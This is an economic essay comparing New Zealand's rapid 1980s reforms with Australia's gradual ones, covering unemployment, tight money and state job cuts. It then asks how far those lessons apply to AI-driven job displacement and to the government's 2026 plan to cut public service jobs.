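The Australian and New Zealand economies had moved in parallel for most of the twentieth century. In 1983, according to Hazledine and Quiggin, Australia's output per person was only 5% higher than New Zealand's. Both countries then elected Labour governments after a currency crisis, and both governments floated the currency and freed the banks early on. They differed in how quickly they made their other reforms. New Zealand had a single chamber of parliament and no state governments, so a few ministers could push through almost anything. An Australian government had to win over the states, powerful unions and an upper house it seldom controlled. The difference in pace therefore came largely from politics rather than economic conditions, which makes the comparison more useful for judging the effect of speed.

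Australia's main bargain was the Prices and Incomes Accord, in which unions agreed to limit pay rises in return for better public services and benefits and a say in economic policy. In *Economic Reform*, Easton and Gerritsen (1996) used OECD figures to compare what followed in Australia and New Zealand.

| 1985–92 | New Zealand | Australia | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | −5.6% | +14.6% | +8.4% |
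| Output | −0.6% | +16.8% | +19.7% |
| Output per worker, yearly growth | 0.7% | 0.3% | 1.4% |
| Volume of exports | +19.2% | +60.0% | +52.7% |
| Unemployment rate in 1986 | 4.0% | 8.0% | 7.7% |
| Unemployment rate in 1992 | 10.3% | 10.7% | 7.5% |

Total jobs and output exaggerate Australia's lead, apparently because its population was growing faster. New Zealand's output fell by 15% relative to Australia's, but its output per person fell by only 7%, from 98% of the Australian level to 91%. Gregory (1999), in *Labour Market Outcomes in the UK, NZ, Australia and the US*, used the employment-to-population ratio to allow for population. New Zealand's ratio still fell by 10 points in the six years after 1984, and its losses relative to the other three countries were far larger than in any other period of the previous fifty years.

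The income gap between Australia and New Zealand kept growing. Hazledine and Quiggin put Australia's output per person 33% above New Zealand's by about 2000. In *How New Zealand fell further behind*, Quiggin (2015) put New Zealand's income per person 35% behind Australia's.

Australia compares less well on unemployment. It started the period with twice New Zealand's rate and still had a slightly higher rate in 1992, although New Zealand's rose much more, by 6.3 percentage points compared with 2.7. Easton and Gerritsen give an average over the seven years of 8.2% for New Zealand and 8.1% for Australia, but the annual rates from New Zealand's own survey average only 7.0% for 1986–92.

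Australia gained more jobs, but Gregory found that real wages there stayed roughly flat once the Accord began, and Easton and Gerritsen attribute the slow growth in output per worker mostly to the priority the Accord gave to employment. The Accord also makes it hard to use Australia to measure the effect of speed, because a government could adopt a wage bargain without a slow timetable, or a slow timetable without a wage bargain.

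### Output lost against the old trend

Dalziel compared New Zealand with its own past instead. In an early paper that Bill Rosenberg, who worked at the same university, circulated by email, he assumed that output per working-age person would otherwise have kept growing at 0.795% a year, its average between the peaks of 1966/67 and 1981/82. He then added up the shortfall:

lost output = the sum over years of (output on the old trend − actual output)

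From 1987/88 to 1993/94, the loss totalled $11,500 per working-age person in 1991/92 prices, or 32% of one year's GDP, an average of about 4.6% a year for seven years. Dalziel (2002), in *New Zealand's Economic Reforms*, again found a large loss of output after 1987, and found that low-income households had over 3% less real income per person in 1996 than in 1984.

The size of the loss depends heavily on the assumed trend. If assumed growth after 1981/82 is a quarter of a percentage point lower each year, the loss shrinks by about half, or 16% of a year's GDP. New Zealand was running short of foreign currency in 1984 and might well have grown more slowly under its old policies. It might also have grown faster under gradual reform, as Australia did, and then the loss would be larger than Dalziel estimated. His figure covers everything that held output down after 1987, including high interest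 rates, so it can't show how much of the loss came from the speed of reform.

### High interest rates and a strong dollar

While restructuring the state, the government was also trying to cut inflation from more than 10% a year, eventually to a target of 0–2%. It relied on the Reserve Bank, the central bank, to do this with high interest rates. In September 1987 the bank's economists saw little or no progress and had little confidence that inflation would settle much below 10%, according to Croaking Cassandra's *The 1987 crash* (2017), a blog post by the economist Michael Reddell, then a young analyst at the bank. The reforms had made the bank's task harder, since the new goods and services tax had pushed inflation to a record in late 1986.

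High interest rates attracted foreign money, which raised the exchange rate. A meat company that sold a shipment for US$100,000 would receive NZ$200,000 if the New Zealand dollar was worth 50 American cents, but only about NZ$167,000 at 60 cents, while its wages and other costs at home kept rising. Imports also became cheaper, so factories serving the home market lost customers. Easton and Gerritsen add that the government kept running large deficits, which left the central bank to reduce inflation alone.

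In Australia, pay rose more slowly than prices under the Accord, which made exporters more competitive. Australia's exports grew three times as fast as New Zealand's. The import share of the market rose by 42% in New Zealand and 24% in Australia. These figures fit the view that the strong New Zealand dollar caused much of the harm, because companies that might have hired redundant workers were losing sales at home and abroad.

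Australia's recession is further evidence that tight money could have caused New Zealand's high unemployment without rapid reform. Australia had reformed gradually, yet its unemployment reached 10.7% in a severe recession. Easton and Gerritsen blame that recession on excessive tightening by the Australian authorities from the late 1980s.

Margaret Thatcher's government also made radical reforms in Britain, and Gregory found that British employment did worst from 1979 to 1984, just after they began. But Britain was also fighting inflation in those years, so we can't tell there either whether the speed of reform or the fight against inflation did the harm. Gregory suspects that monetary policy caused a considerable part of the poor results in both countries, and argues that New Zealand's was too tight throughout. He does not estimate how many jobs were lost as a result.

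Huntly lost half its miners in April 1987 because the coal business was required to make a profit, not because money was tight. Tight money does help explain why so few other employers were hiring. New Zealand also cut inflation quickly, but it did this through interest rates rather than structural reform. It could have turned its departments into companies in one day and still taken several more years to reduce inflation.

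### The share crash and the spending cuts

Share prices fell around the world in October 1987, and Hazledine and Quiggin say New Zealand's fell furthest. They think the early removal of controls on finance contributed to the damage. Average unemployment rose from 4.0% in 1987 to 5.6% in 1988, which fits the timing of the crash. But the state job cuts had begun six months before the crash, and unemployment kept rising for years after it. Reddell and Sleeman (2008), in *Some perspectives on past recessions*, conclude that international events played a significant part in triggering every New Zealand recession since the mid-1960s, and that domestic pressures or imbalances made each one worse. On that view, the crash helped start a downturn that high interest rates and restructuring then prolonged.

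The spending cuts of 1991 came too late to have started the rise in unemployment. Unemployment had already reached 7.8% in 1990, so the cuts could account for at most the last 2.5 points of the 6.3-point rise. Public spending had not shrunk under Labour either. By Easton and Gerritsen's figures, the volume of government consumption grew by 8.1% between 1983/84 and 1990/91, almost as much as the whole economy.

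Benefit cuts in April 1991 probably deepened the recession, because they took money from people who were likely to spend nearly all of it, often in towns that had already lost wages. But much of the world was also in recession, and unemployment was rising in Australia without similar cuts, so the cuts are unlikely to explain all of those 2.5 points.

### Labour law last

Critics and some supporters blame the order of the reforms, because firms faced foreign competition while the award system still limited how far they could cut pay.

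Australia does not fit this argument well, because it made its reforms in much the same order. It floated its dollar and deregulated finance early, made its large tariff cuts after 1988, and was still struggling with labour market reform in 1995, yet employment grew. Reforming labour law last therefore does not have to destroy jobs, at least if something else holds pay down, as the Accord did in Australia. New Zealand had no such agreement, and Easton and Gerritsen doubt that its unions were united enough to deliver one.

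Wages in New Zealand factories also give the argument little support. *Trade and the Wage Structure*, by Blumenfeld, Crawford and Walsh, followed 12 manufacturing industries from 1978 to 1998 and found that import competition had no detectable effect on wages, and that this did not change after the Employment Contracts Act. If the award system had stopped employers from cutting pay, wages should have become more sensitive to imports once it was gone. This test is weak, because only seven of the 21 years came after the Act and broad industry groups can hide large differences between firms.

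The order of the reforms may have mattered more through the exchange rate. The government deregulated finance while it was still running a budget deficit, so foreign money could flow in and push up the New Zealand dollar just as manufacturers were losing their protection. Brash and his critics both consider this plausible, but they don't estimate how much harm it did.

### Whether New Zealand started in worse shape

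Defenders of the reforms reply that New Zealand began with more controls and larger imbalances than Australia, so its adjustment was bound to hurt more. Hazledine and Quiggin doubt that this explains the slow growth, because an economy held back by bad rules has more to gain from removing them and should grow faster afterwards.

They also reject bad luck as an explanation. With 1984 set at 100, the terms of trade (export prices divided by import prices) averaged 112.4 in New Zealand over the next two decades and 91.8 in Australia. Trade was about a quarter of GDP, so the difference was worth roughly 5% of GDP a year to New Zealand.

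The reformers' reply is stronger on unemployment. Brash reports that the railways cut their staff from 23,000 to 5,000 while carrying more freight. Those 18,000 jobs were equal to about 1% of the national labour force. A country with many surplus jobs will have low unemployment before reform and will lose more jobs than its neighbour whether it reforms quickly or slowly. Such jobs probably explain some of the difference between New Zealand's 4% unemployment in 1986 and Australia's 8%.

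Brash also points to the fall in unemployment after 1992. Economic growth returned too, but not fast enough for New Zealand to catch up with Australia. Hazledine and Quiggin put New Zealand's growth at 3.7% a year and Australia's at almost 4%, even when counting from the bottom of the recession in 1992, the most favourable starting point.

Grimes, a co-author of the best-known defence of the reforms, accepts that the country's relative decline continued until the mid-1990s. He finds that New Zealand's real national income per person grew faster from 1994 to 2018 than that of 15 other rich countries, including Britain and the United States but not Australia. His measure includes gains from higher export prices, which real GDP leaves out. The share of working-age people with jobs also rose, from 72% in 1986 to 77% in 2019. These are real successes, but they do not show that speed was necessary,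 since a slower programme might have achieved them with less unemployment.

Others argue that New Zealand fell behind because it stopped reforming. The Centre for Independent Studies (2015), an Australian think tank that favours free markets, says most major reform ended in 1993. Hartwich (2026), in *Australia and New Zealand face productivity crisis as economic reform stalls*, says that reform benefited both countries before it stalled. A halt in 1993 might explain slow growth later, but it cannot have caused unemployment that peaked in 1991 and 1992. Even Kasper, who credited the Employment Contracts Act with creating many jobs, later gave New Zealand's record only a "Pass" and Australia's a "Credit" in *Losing Sight of the Lodestar of Economic Freedom*.

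### Fast and slow reforms inside New Zealand

Comparing reforms within New Zealand avoids some of these problems, because farmers, miners and factory workers were all subject to the same monetary policy. The government ended farm subsidies and created the state companies abruptly, but it reduced protection for manufacturers over many years. If speed caused most of the harm, manufacturing workers should have suffered least.

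At first sight they did. Lang (1998), in *The effect of trade liberalization on wages and employment*, found that opening up to imports reduced employment in protected industries only "somewhat", because much of the adjustment came through wages. His earlier study, *Trade Liberalisation and the New Zealand Labour Market* (1989), explains the method. Lang converted each industry's tariffs and import licences into an equivalent subsidy per worker, and compared industries that lost more of this support between 1986 and 1988 with industries that lost less:

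percentage change in jobs ≈ 1.4 × change in yearly subsidy per worker, in units of $10,000

On this estimate, an industry with 1,000 workers would lose about 14 jobs if it lost $10 million a year in support, which means each job saved by protection cost about $700,000 a year. The margin of error is wide, from about 6% fewer jobs to 8% more for each $10,000 of support per worker, so the effect could be zero.

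The study may understate the losses. Its data end in 1988, before many of the factory jobs had gone. The main estimate leaves out transport equipment, including car assembly, where job losses were especially heavy. Lang warns that errors in measuring protection would push his results towards zero. Because he compared industries with each other, he could not detect losses that all of them shared, such as those from the strong dollar.

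Blumenfeld and colleagues concluded the opposite, that employers responded to imports by cutting jobs rather than wages. But they present regressions only for wages, so their paper offers less direct evidence on jobs than Lang's.

Manufacturing lost about a quarter of its jobs between 1987 and 1993, despite the gradual timetable. The new National government even suspended the tariff cuts for a review after the 1990 election. Car assembly had the longest transition, but its last plants still closed when the tariff ended in 1998. Phasing gave their workers extra years of wages and meant that they lost their jobs when national unemployment was 7.8% rather than 10.3%.

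Lang notes that the government had announced the tariff cuts well in advance and that people had reason to believe it would carry them out. Factory owners therefore had time to prepare, but Huntly's miners could not prepare in 19 days. If manufacturing workers did fare better, the advance notice may have helped them as much as the slow timetable did.

The three groups also differed in ways unrelated to pace. Factories already had to sell what they made, whereas the loss-making state coal business employed far more people than it needed. Miners often lived in towns with one main employer. Farmers lost their support almost as abruptly as the miners lost their jobs, but unlike the miners or the meat workers, they had land to fall back on. How badly people fared seems to have depended at least as much on what they owned and who else was hiring nearby as on how quickly the rules changed.

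### How much unemployment came from speed

The comparison with Australia gives a rough ceiling on how much speed added to New Zealand's unemployment rate. If the rate would have risen by 2.7 points under gradual reform, as Australia's did, the other 3.6 points came from everything that New Zealand did differently or had to undo. That includes tighter monetary policy, the spending cuts and the end of overstaffing, so speed's own share should be smaller. The ceiling could be higher, because Australia's rise came partly from its own interest-rate mistakes, and a gradual New Zealand might have had a smaller rise without similar ones.

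A second estimate starts from the state companies, where change was most abrupt. Employment in state trading enterprises fell by 62,100 between 1987 and 1995. Subtracting the 18,000 Telecom workers whose jobs merely changed owner leaves at most 44,100 lost jobs. The effect on unemployment depends on whether employers hired more people when more were looking:

| Assumption | Extra people unemployed | Percentage points of unemployment |
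|---|---|---|
| All the jobs go within four years, and 9% of those out of work find a job each month | about 10,000 | 0.6 |
| Employers hire nobody extra, so each lost job leaves one more person out of work | 44,100 | 2.6 |

The first row uses the low job-finding rate of 1991–92. The second is an extreme case, but it is closer to the nearly flat hiring of those years. Together they suggest the rapid state job cuts caused between a tenth and two-fifths of the 6.3-point rise. The calculation leaves out job losses among meat workers and at shops that lost customers, which would raise the total. It also includes some jobs that a slower programme would have cut anyway and others that moved to contractors, and removing these would lower the total.

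Rapid job cuts and tight money also made each other more harmful. If there had been plenty of vacancies, most of those workers would have found jobs fairly soon, and the effect would have been near the bottom of the range. If the state had cut staff slowly, fewer people would have been competing for the same vacancies during the recession. Some of the harm therefore came from doing both at once, and it makes little sense to assign that part to either one alone.

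Australia cannot settle the question, because one comparison has to account for several differences:

gap between the countries = effect of speed + effect of tighter money + effect of the Accord + other differences

Only the gap between New Zealand and Australia is known, so any estimate of the effect of speed depends on what one assumes about the other differences between them, which may be large. *Why has Australia Done Better than New Zealand?* (2005), an Australian Treasury paper, finds that location and population density could account for the gap in productivity levels between New Zealand and the Australian states. The economics blog Anti-Dismal (2011) quotes a study that questions comparisons of the two economies' totals because it finds that they grow in fundamentally different ways. Hazledine and Quiggin reply that distance and size can make a country poorer but do not explain why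 it should suddenly fall further behind. Their reply is fair on long-run growth, but it does not help to separate the effect of speed from that of interest rates.

The two labour markets were also connected, because New Zealanders could move to Australia and work there freely. New Zealand lost an average of 0.4% of its population a year through net migration between 1985 and 1990, according to Grimes. Some of those who left would otherwise have been unemployed, and those who went to Australia added to its labour force. New Zealand's unemployment rate therefore understates how many people could not find work there, and the reforms also affected the Australian rate used for comparison.

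## How far the comparison carries over to AI

By late 2026 AI had not removed jobs anywhere near as fast as New Zealand lost them in 1987 and 1988, and nearly nine in ten New Zealand firms that used AI reported no effect on their total employment. Young people looking for a first job may be an exception. New Zealand's evidence on how redundancy affects individual workers carries over to AI fairly well, and its evidence on towns less well. The country's eventual recovery is the least reliable guide, because the reforms ended and AI is still improving.

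### Whether AI is removing jobs abruptly

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures their progress by the length of task they can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) puts this at about one hour for March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks. On METR's tasks, which are largely in software, the length doubles about every 3.6 months, a roughly tenfold increase in a year.

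Employment has changed far less. MBIE's *Survey of Business Operations 2026* collected 9,904 responses in June and July from firms with six or more employees, which were legally required to respond. *AI Has Not Changed How Many People Businesses Employ* (Strydom, 2026), a law firm's summary of the official results, reports that 52% of these firms use AI and another 18% plan to. Among the firms using AI, 88% said it had not affected their overall employment in the past year, 58% said their workers had become more productive, and 46% said it had automated tasks workers used to do. *AI productivity gains reshape workforce planning for NZ businesses* (Hines, 2026) lists faster access to accurate information as the benefit these firms mentioned most often.

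If 12% of firms using AI saw some effect on employment, they make up about 6% of all the firms covered, and some of them may have hired more people. But the survey counts firms, not jobs, so a café with six staff can count for as much as a bank with thousands. Around Hamilton in 1988–90, a few large employers made most of the recorded job cuts, so a survey of firms there could have found that most had cut nobody. Also, about half the firms invited in 2026 did not reply, although they were legally required to.

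Executives abroad gave similar answers. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 of them in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. They expected it to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over the next three. New Zealand employers cut 6.8% of jobs in the year to November 1988, about 30 times the yearly pace the executives expected. But the executives made their forecasts by March 2026, and if the length of task that AI can handle has kept growing at the rate METR measured, it has more than quadrupled since then.

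Official studies of occupations exposed to AI also reach cautious conclusions. An occupation is more exposed the more its requirements overlap with what AI can do. DEWR, Australia's employment department, found early signs of modestly slower job growth in some highly exposed occupations, but no proof that AI has caused large job losses. In the Statistics Canada report *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada*, Do, Sood and Johnston (2026) call AI's effect on employment unclear.

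The clearest sign of harm comes from American payroll records. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. Most of the gap came from reduced hiring rather than layoffs, according to News Wire's *One in four New Zealand teenagers looking for work is unemployed* (2026). But a Statistics Canada study, reported by Head Topics in November 2026, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Canadian employers were also hiring fewer young people for jobs with little exposure to AI. Both findings could be right, because a general fall in youth hiring can hide a smaller extra fall in exposed jobs. Still, the Canadian finding is a reason not to blame AI whenever young people struggle to find work.

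A few years without a rise in unemployment are weak evidence that none is coming. New Zealand's reforms began in 1984, yet average unemployment was no higher in 1987 than in 1986. Unlike the firms now using AI, though, the new state companies were by 1987 subject to a law requiring them to make a profit from a particular day, and anyone who knew how overstaffed they were could have expected cuts.

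### The labour market in late 2026

New Zealand's unemployment rate was 5.7% in the September 2026 quarter, or 174,000 people, according to Xinhua's *New Zealand unemployment rate up to 5.7 pct in Q3* (2026). A broader measure, which also counts people who want more hours and some who are not actively looking for work, was 13.8%. Total employment barely changed over the quarter, at 2.89 million, but full-time employment fell by 17,000 while part-time employment rose by 15,000. These figures don't show what caused the changes, and a weak economy could explain all of them.

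New Zealand's unemployment rate of 5.7% was the highest in 11 years, and nearly half of the unemployed had been looking for work for more than six months (Oliver, 2026, *Unemployment rises to 5.7% but the problem isn't just how many*). Regional rates ranged from 3.3% in Otago to 8.3% in Northland. In 1992, when the national rate was almost twice as high, 53% of the unemployed had been out of work for more than six months. People who lose their jobs now are therefore entering a labour market where finding work is often slow, as it was in 1992, although a much smaller share of the workforce is unemployed.

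The main finding about unemployment after 1987 is that it stayed high largely because employers hired hardly any more people when twice as many were looking for work. That could happen whether applicants had lost their jobs to a new law or to software. The finding applies to AI if people lose jobs faster than other employers take them on, and so far there is little sign of that among experienced workers.

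Unemployment is much higher among young people. According to News Wire, the New Zealand Institute of Economic Research (NZIER), an independent think tank, estimates that unemployment in the year to June 2026 was 25.3% among people aged 15 to 19, 12% among those aged 20 to 24, and 3.5% among those aged 25 and over. The teenage rate also passed 20% in the early 1990s, but at that time older workers were losing their jobs too.

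NZIER blames the fall in youth employment on several things, including two years of weak business activity, self-checkouts and ordering screens, easier hiring of migrants on work visas, and uncertainty about AI. Much of the decline has been in work that AI does little of. Since 2023, youth employment has fallen by 13% in retail, food and accommodation, which provide 35% of young people's jobs, and by 10% in construction. The 16% fall in professional and administrative work is more consistent with an effect of AI, but ordinary caution about hiring could also explain it. NZIER argues that "AI does not need to be widely adopted to hurt young workers", because an employer who cannot tell which skills will be useful in three years may put off hiring anyone.

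The two periods match most closely in how reduced hiring affects young people. In the late 1980s, many of those affected had not yet had a job to lose. If AI reduces employment mainly by reducing hiring, layoff statistics will again leave out much of the harm.

The government has responded partly by tightening access to benefits, as an earlier government did in 1991. From November 2026, single people aged 18 and 19 can get the unemployment benefit only if their parents together earn $67,225 or less, or if they cannot rely on their parents. According to NZIER, the Ministry of Social Development found that the costs to young people and their families would probably far outweigh the gains. A quarter of the teenage labour force is unemployed, so the first result is likely to be more applicants for the same vacancies, as it probably was after the 1991 cuts.

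### Who decides when the jobs go

Parliament chose 1 April 1987 as the date the new state companies would begin work. With AI, each employer decides separately whether to change how people work, and those decisions could happen over many years.

Strydom describes an economic argument for expecting slow change. In *Messy Jobs*, the economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu treat a job as a bundle of tasks. AI can take over some jobs task by task, because an employer can separate and check each task, such as drafting standard letters. In other jobs, judgement, coordination and responsibility tie the tasks together, and giving one task to a machine makes the others harder. The whole job then tends to stay with a person, even if AI could do several of its tasks well.

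The economist Luigi Zingales replies that employers can reorganise a messy job into separate tasks. Garicano's own earlier research with Paul Heaton gives this some support. They found that spending on information technology helped American police departments reduce crime or solve more cases only in departments that had also changed how they were managed. If AI follows the same pattern, the timing of large job losses will depend on when employers reorganise, which could be long after the technology is good enough.

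New Zealand's state businesses are an example of how suddenly employers can cut jobs. The railways had probably been overstaffed for years, but their managers made the deepest cuts after the rules changed, not because a new technology forced them to. Sudden job losses from AI could begin in a similar way if a recession or new owners pushed many employers to make changes they had been putting off. These employers can all buy the same AI models, so they would not have to wait for one another.

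### Which workers and places are exposed

The workers most at risk from AI are quite different from those who lost their jobs in the 1980s. The best estimate for New Zealand is by Tavares (2026), in *AI and New Zealand's Productivity Challenge*, a paper for the International Monetary Fund (IMF). She scored each occupation's exposure to AI by how much the abilities it requires overlap with what AI can do. She then used job characteristics such as responsibility, communication and the seriousness of errors to judge whether AI is more likely to help workers or replace them. Judges, for example, are highly exposed, but society is unlikely to let AI decide cases without them. Many clerical workers are also highly exposed, and their job characteristics protect them less from being replaced.

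About 60% of New Zealand workers are in highly exposed occupations. The main text puts 33% of workers in occupations where AI is more likely to help and 27% in those with a higher risk of displacement. The paper's summary instead puts the higher-risk group at about a third of all workers. Its figures for each sex, 35.8% of women and 21.2% of men, offer a check:

share of all workers = (women's share of jobs × 35.8%) + (men's share of jobs × 21.2%)

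Even if women held half of all jobs, the result would be 28.5%, so the 27% is more likely to be right.

At current employment, 27% is about 780,000 people. This figure gives a sense of scale but is not a forecast of job losses, because Tavares set the line between high and low exposure at the median, and some occupations will always be above the median however little AI can do. New Zealand had 111,500 fewer people in work in 1991 than in 1986, or about 6.6% of its labour force at the time. The same proportional loss today would be around 200,000 jobs, about a quarter of the jobs at higher risk.

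Men held most of the full-time jobs that were lost in the reform years. The jobs at higher risk from AI are mostly in the middle of the income range, and women hold more of them than men because they do much of the country's clerical and back-office work. Occupations with low exposure to AI, which are often manual, employ 47.8% of men and 31% of women. Māori job losses were heavy mainly because Māori workers were concentrated in shrinking industries. Any group that depends heavily on a few occupations is vulnerable in the same way, and clerical workers may now be in that position.

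This difference also affects household incomes, because AI could remove some of the service jobs whose growth partly offset men's losses after 1987. A couple can often survive on one wage for a while, but an office worker who loses her job may get no main benefit if her husband is still working, and New Zealand still has no general unemployment insurance.

The evidence that hard-hit towns took decades to catch up applies only partly to AI, because those towns had lost far more jobs than other places. Nearly every town has clerical workers in its schools, shops, medical practices and council offices, so cuts in such jobs would probably be spread more evenly. Moving away would help less than usual if office jobs were disappearing everywhere. The studies compared badly hit areas with others, so they cannot show what happens when every area loses a similar share of its jobs. They are more useful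 for a town with one large call centre or processing office, which could lose it as quickly as Huntly lost half its miners.

The experience of individual workers is a better guide. The displaced workers Hyslop and Townsend studied came from many industries and mostly had qualifications, yet five years later they were still earning less than similar workers. There is no obvious reason to expect people who lose jobs to AI to do better. They could do worse. When one firm closes, its bookkeepers can take their skills to another, but if AI does the bookkeeping everywhere, those skills lose value with every employer.

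### The plan to cut 8,700 public service jobs

The closest parallel to 1987 in New Zealand today is a government plan to cut public service jobs by a date the government has chosen. In May 2026 the finance minister, Nicola Willis, announced that the core public service would shrink by about 8,700 jobs, to the equivalent of 55,000 full-time staff, by the middle of 2029. The government expected to save $2.4 billion over four years, partly by using more AI and other digital tools. The plan excluded the police, the Defence Force and Health New Zealand, which runs the public hospitals.

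Staff numbers had risen slightly by June 2026, so the cut needed was 8,912 jobs, or 14%, according to *NZ public service chiefs told to model 15% staff cuts* (Tilo, 2026). Departments also have to make room for about 2,400 new roles that the government has already funded, so more than 11,000 existing jobs might go.

| | State trading businesses from 1987 | Core public service from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
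| Staff at the start | 83,700 | 63,912 |
| Net jobs lost | At most 44,100 by 1995 | 8,912 planned by mid-2029 |
| Share of the national labour force | Up to 2.6% | 0.3% |
| Warning | 19 days in Huntly between the announcement and individual notices | About three years for the overall target |
| Places most affected | Many towns with one main employer | Wellington, with 41.2% of staff |
| Immediate cause | A legal duty to make a profit | A limit on staff numbers |

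The effect on national unemployment should be small. If 8,912 jobs disappear evenly over 37 months, about 241 people a month would lose one. The number out of work at any time would then settle at:

people out of work = people losing jobs each month ÷ monthly chance of finding a new one

Even at the 9% monthly chance of the early 1990s, this comes to about 2,700 people, or less than 0.1% of the labour force. If employers did no extra hiring, all 8,912 job losses would eventually add to unemployment, raising the rate by 0.3 percentage points. If the cuts were spread proportionally, Wellington would lose about 3,700 jobs. That would hurt a city of government offices, but unlike Huntly, Wellington has many other employers.

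Willis said that much of the reduction would come from not replacing people who leave. Staff numbers would have to shrink by about 4.9% a year to reach the target. If more people than that leave each year anyway, a hiring freeze could in principle be enough. But departments will have to replace some of them, such as prison officers and front-line benefit staff. A freeze also protects current staff partly by shutting out young people, including graduates, who would otherwise have joined the public service.

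Announcing the overall target three years ahead also does not give each worker three years' notice. News Wire's *MCERT super-ministry proposes 400 job cuts before election* (2026) reports that the Ministry for Cities, Environment, Regions and Transport (MCERT), a new department, proposed on 14 October 2026 to cut its roles from 1,675 to 1,275 by April 2027. Staff had 20 days to comment, about as long as Huntly's miners waited for their notices. The miners were waiting to hear who would go, whereas MCERT's staff could still argue against the proposal, and the cuts were not due to be complete until April.

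The government chose its target before anyone knew how much work AI could take over. RNZ's *How to cut public sector jobs* (2026) draws on 16 official documents about the plan. In November 2025 officials considered a smaller cut, to 57,400, and warned that even a cut of that size had not been made since the reforms of the early 1990s. In April 2026, when the minister asked them to start from 55,000, they advised allowing perhaps two more years, until 2031. Brian Roche, the Public Service Commissioner, supported the 2029 deadline and thought the cut should be "seen as a minimum", so that the government would get the full value of AI. RNZ found little detailed modelling of how the cuts would work, what they would save or what the extra AI would cost.

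Cabinet papers also warned that savings from AI might come slowly and that a tight limit could lead departments to hire more contractors, as the state electricity company did in the 1980s. *Hot off the Press on the SIZE of the Public Service* (Poole, 2026) cites official figures showing that spending on consultants had already risen by 7.2% in a year, to $655 million. The same figures show 2% more public servants in June 2026 than a year earlier, so the net reduction had hardly begun.

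Some of the cuts could slow the adoption of AI. In November the Public Service Commission proposed cutting the permanent roles in the Government Digital Delivery Agency from 158 to 113. The agency had been set up seven months earlier to lead the state's use of digital technology. It would now advise departments instead of building services for them, according to News Wire's *Public Service Commission plans to cut nearly a third* (2026), which relies on figures from the Public Service Association, the main union. In *PSA says Greens public service announcement necessary to start rebuild* (2026), part of its campaign against the plan, the union also blames earlier cuts at the Ministry of Social Development for 14,450 people wrongly losing benefit money. If it is right, those earlier cuts have already weakened the ministry that would have to help people who lose their jobs to AI.

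The election of 7 November left the plan undecided. The governing parties won 65 seats, one short of a majority, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Zealand election final results leave Luxon's coalition one seat short*. One of them is New Zealand First, the party that gained most support in 1996 where the reforms had done the most damage. On 29 November the prime minister, Christopher Luxon, met the leader of the centrist Opportunity Party to seek its support, according to The Straits Times' *New Zealand PM Luxon holds 'constructive' coalition talks with Opportunity's Wong* (2026). Oliver (2026), in *Kingmaker or spoiler*, thinks a new government is unlikely before the new year. Labour had promised to halt the MCERT restructure, and the Greens had promised to reverse the whole plan. The next government can use or ignore the options that department heads have had to prepare for cutting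 15% of their staff.

The plan gives public servants far more warning than the miners had, but as in 1987, ministers fixed the result in advance and left managers to find the savings. If AI cannot do the work by 2029, departments will have to drop services, pay contractors or miss the target. New Zealand's records from the 1980s are not much help in designing redundancy terms, because nobody seems to have measured whether severance pay or early notice helped state workers find new jobs.

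### Retraining when the next job may also change

Retraining is worthwhile only if the new occupation lasts, and this was already a problem for New Zealand's ACCESS scheme in the late 1980s. AI could make the problem more common, because an office worker who retrains for other office work may find that AI can do much of that too.

A simple formula shows how much this matters. Suppose a course raises someone's pay for as long as their new job lasts, and that jobs in the new occupation disappear at a steady rate d each year. The share of the expected gain that the person will actually receive over T years is:

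(1 − e^(−d × T)) ÷ (d × T)

Over ten years, a retrained worker gets 91% of the gain from the course if jobs disappear at 2% a year, 63% at 10% and 43% at 20%. The course takes just as long in each case, so training that was barely worthwhile in a stable labour market could become a waste of time in one that AI is changing quickly.

American evidence on retraining is more encouraging. *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (2025), by Hyman, Lahey, Ni and Pilossoph, used records of more than 1.6 million spells of publicly funded training between 2012 and 2023. It compared the earnings of trainees from occupations highly exposed to AI with those of similar people who only got help finding a job. Training raised the exposed workers' earnings, and the gain was only a quarter smaller than for workers with low exposure. But exposed workers who trained for occupations that use AI heavily gained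 29% less than those who chose more general training. Teaching displaced clerks to work with AI is therefore not an obvious solution, at least for the fairly low-paid people in these programmes.

New Zealand's general courses did much worse than the American training. Part of the difference may be that the American study measured earnings, whereas the New Zealand studies mainly measured time on benefits and programmes, including the weeks of the course itself. The American gains came from the most recent years, when employers were short of workers, but New Zealand's main programme did more harm as jobs became easier to find. These results are hard to reconcile, and neither country's data provide much evidence about training in a slump caused by AI. Most of the American training also took place before the current generation of AI existed.

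New Zealand's better results came from training people for a particular vacancy. These results probably carry over to AI, because the employer knows what the job involves now and the course is short enough that the job is unlikely to change before the training ends. Firms already do something similar for their own staff. In the 2026 business survey, 66% of firms whose skill needs had changed retrained existing staff, and 22% hired new people. Retraining existing staff doesn't help people who have been made redundant. Government support for apprenticeships, the usual route into a skilled trade, has also shrunk. The number of people on Apprenticeship Boost, a subsidy for employers of apprentices, fell by a third between the 2024 and 2025 financial years, to 17,355, after the government limited it to first-year apprentices.

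Wage subsidies and referral to vacancies should still help people who have been out of work for a long time, because whether these programmes work depends little on which technology eliminated a person's last job. But if employers were hardly hiring, the programmes would again mainly change who got the jobs.

Workers can adapt in ways other than retraining. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (2026), by Manning and Aguirre, measures workers' ability to adapt by combining their savings, age, how well their skills transfer to other occupations and how densely populated their area is. Of the 37.1 million Americans in the quarter of the workforce most exposed to AI, 26.5 million were in occupations with above-average ability to adapt. Many were well-paid professionals who could live on savings while they looked for work. Another 6.1 million highly exposed workers,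 mostly in clerical and administrative jobs, were poorly placed to adapt.

The index agrees with what happened in New Zealand, where farmers with land to fall back on coped better than meat workers who had only their wages. It does not, however, record what happened to anyone who lost a job to AI. A software developer with savings may be more like the farmers, while a receptionist in her fifties is more like the older men at Whakatu.

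### If AI keeps improving

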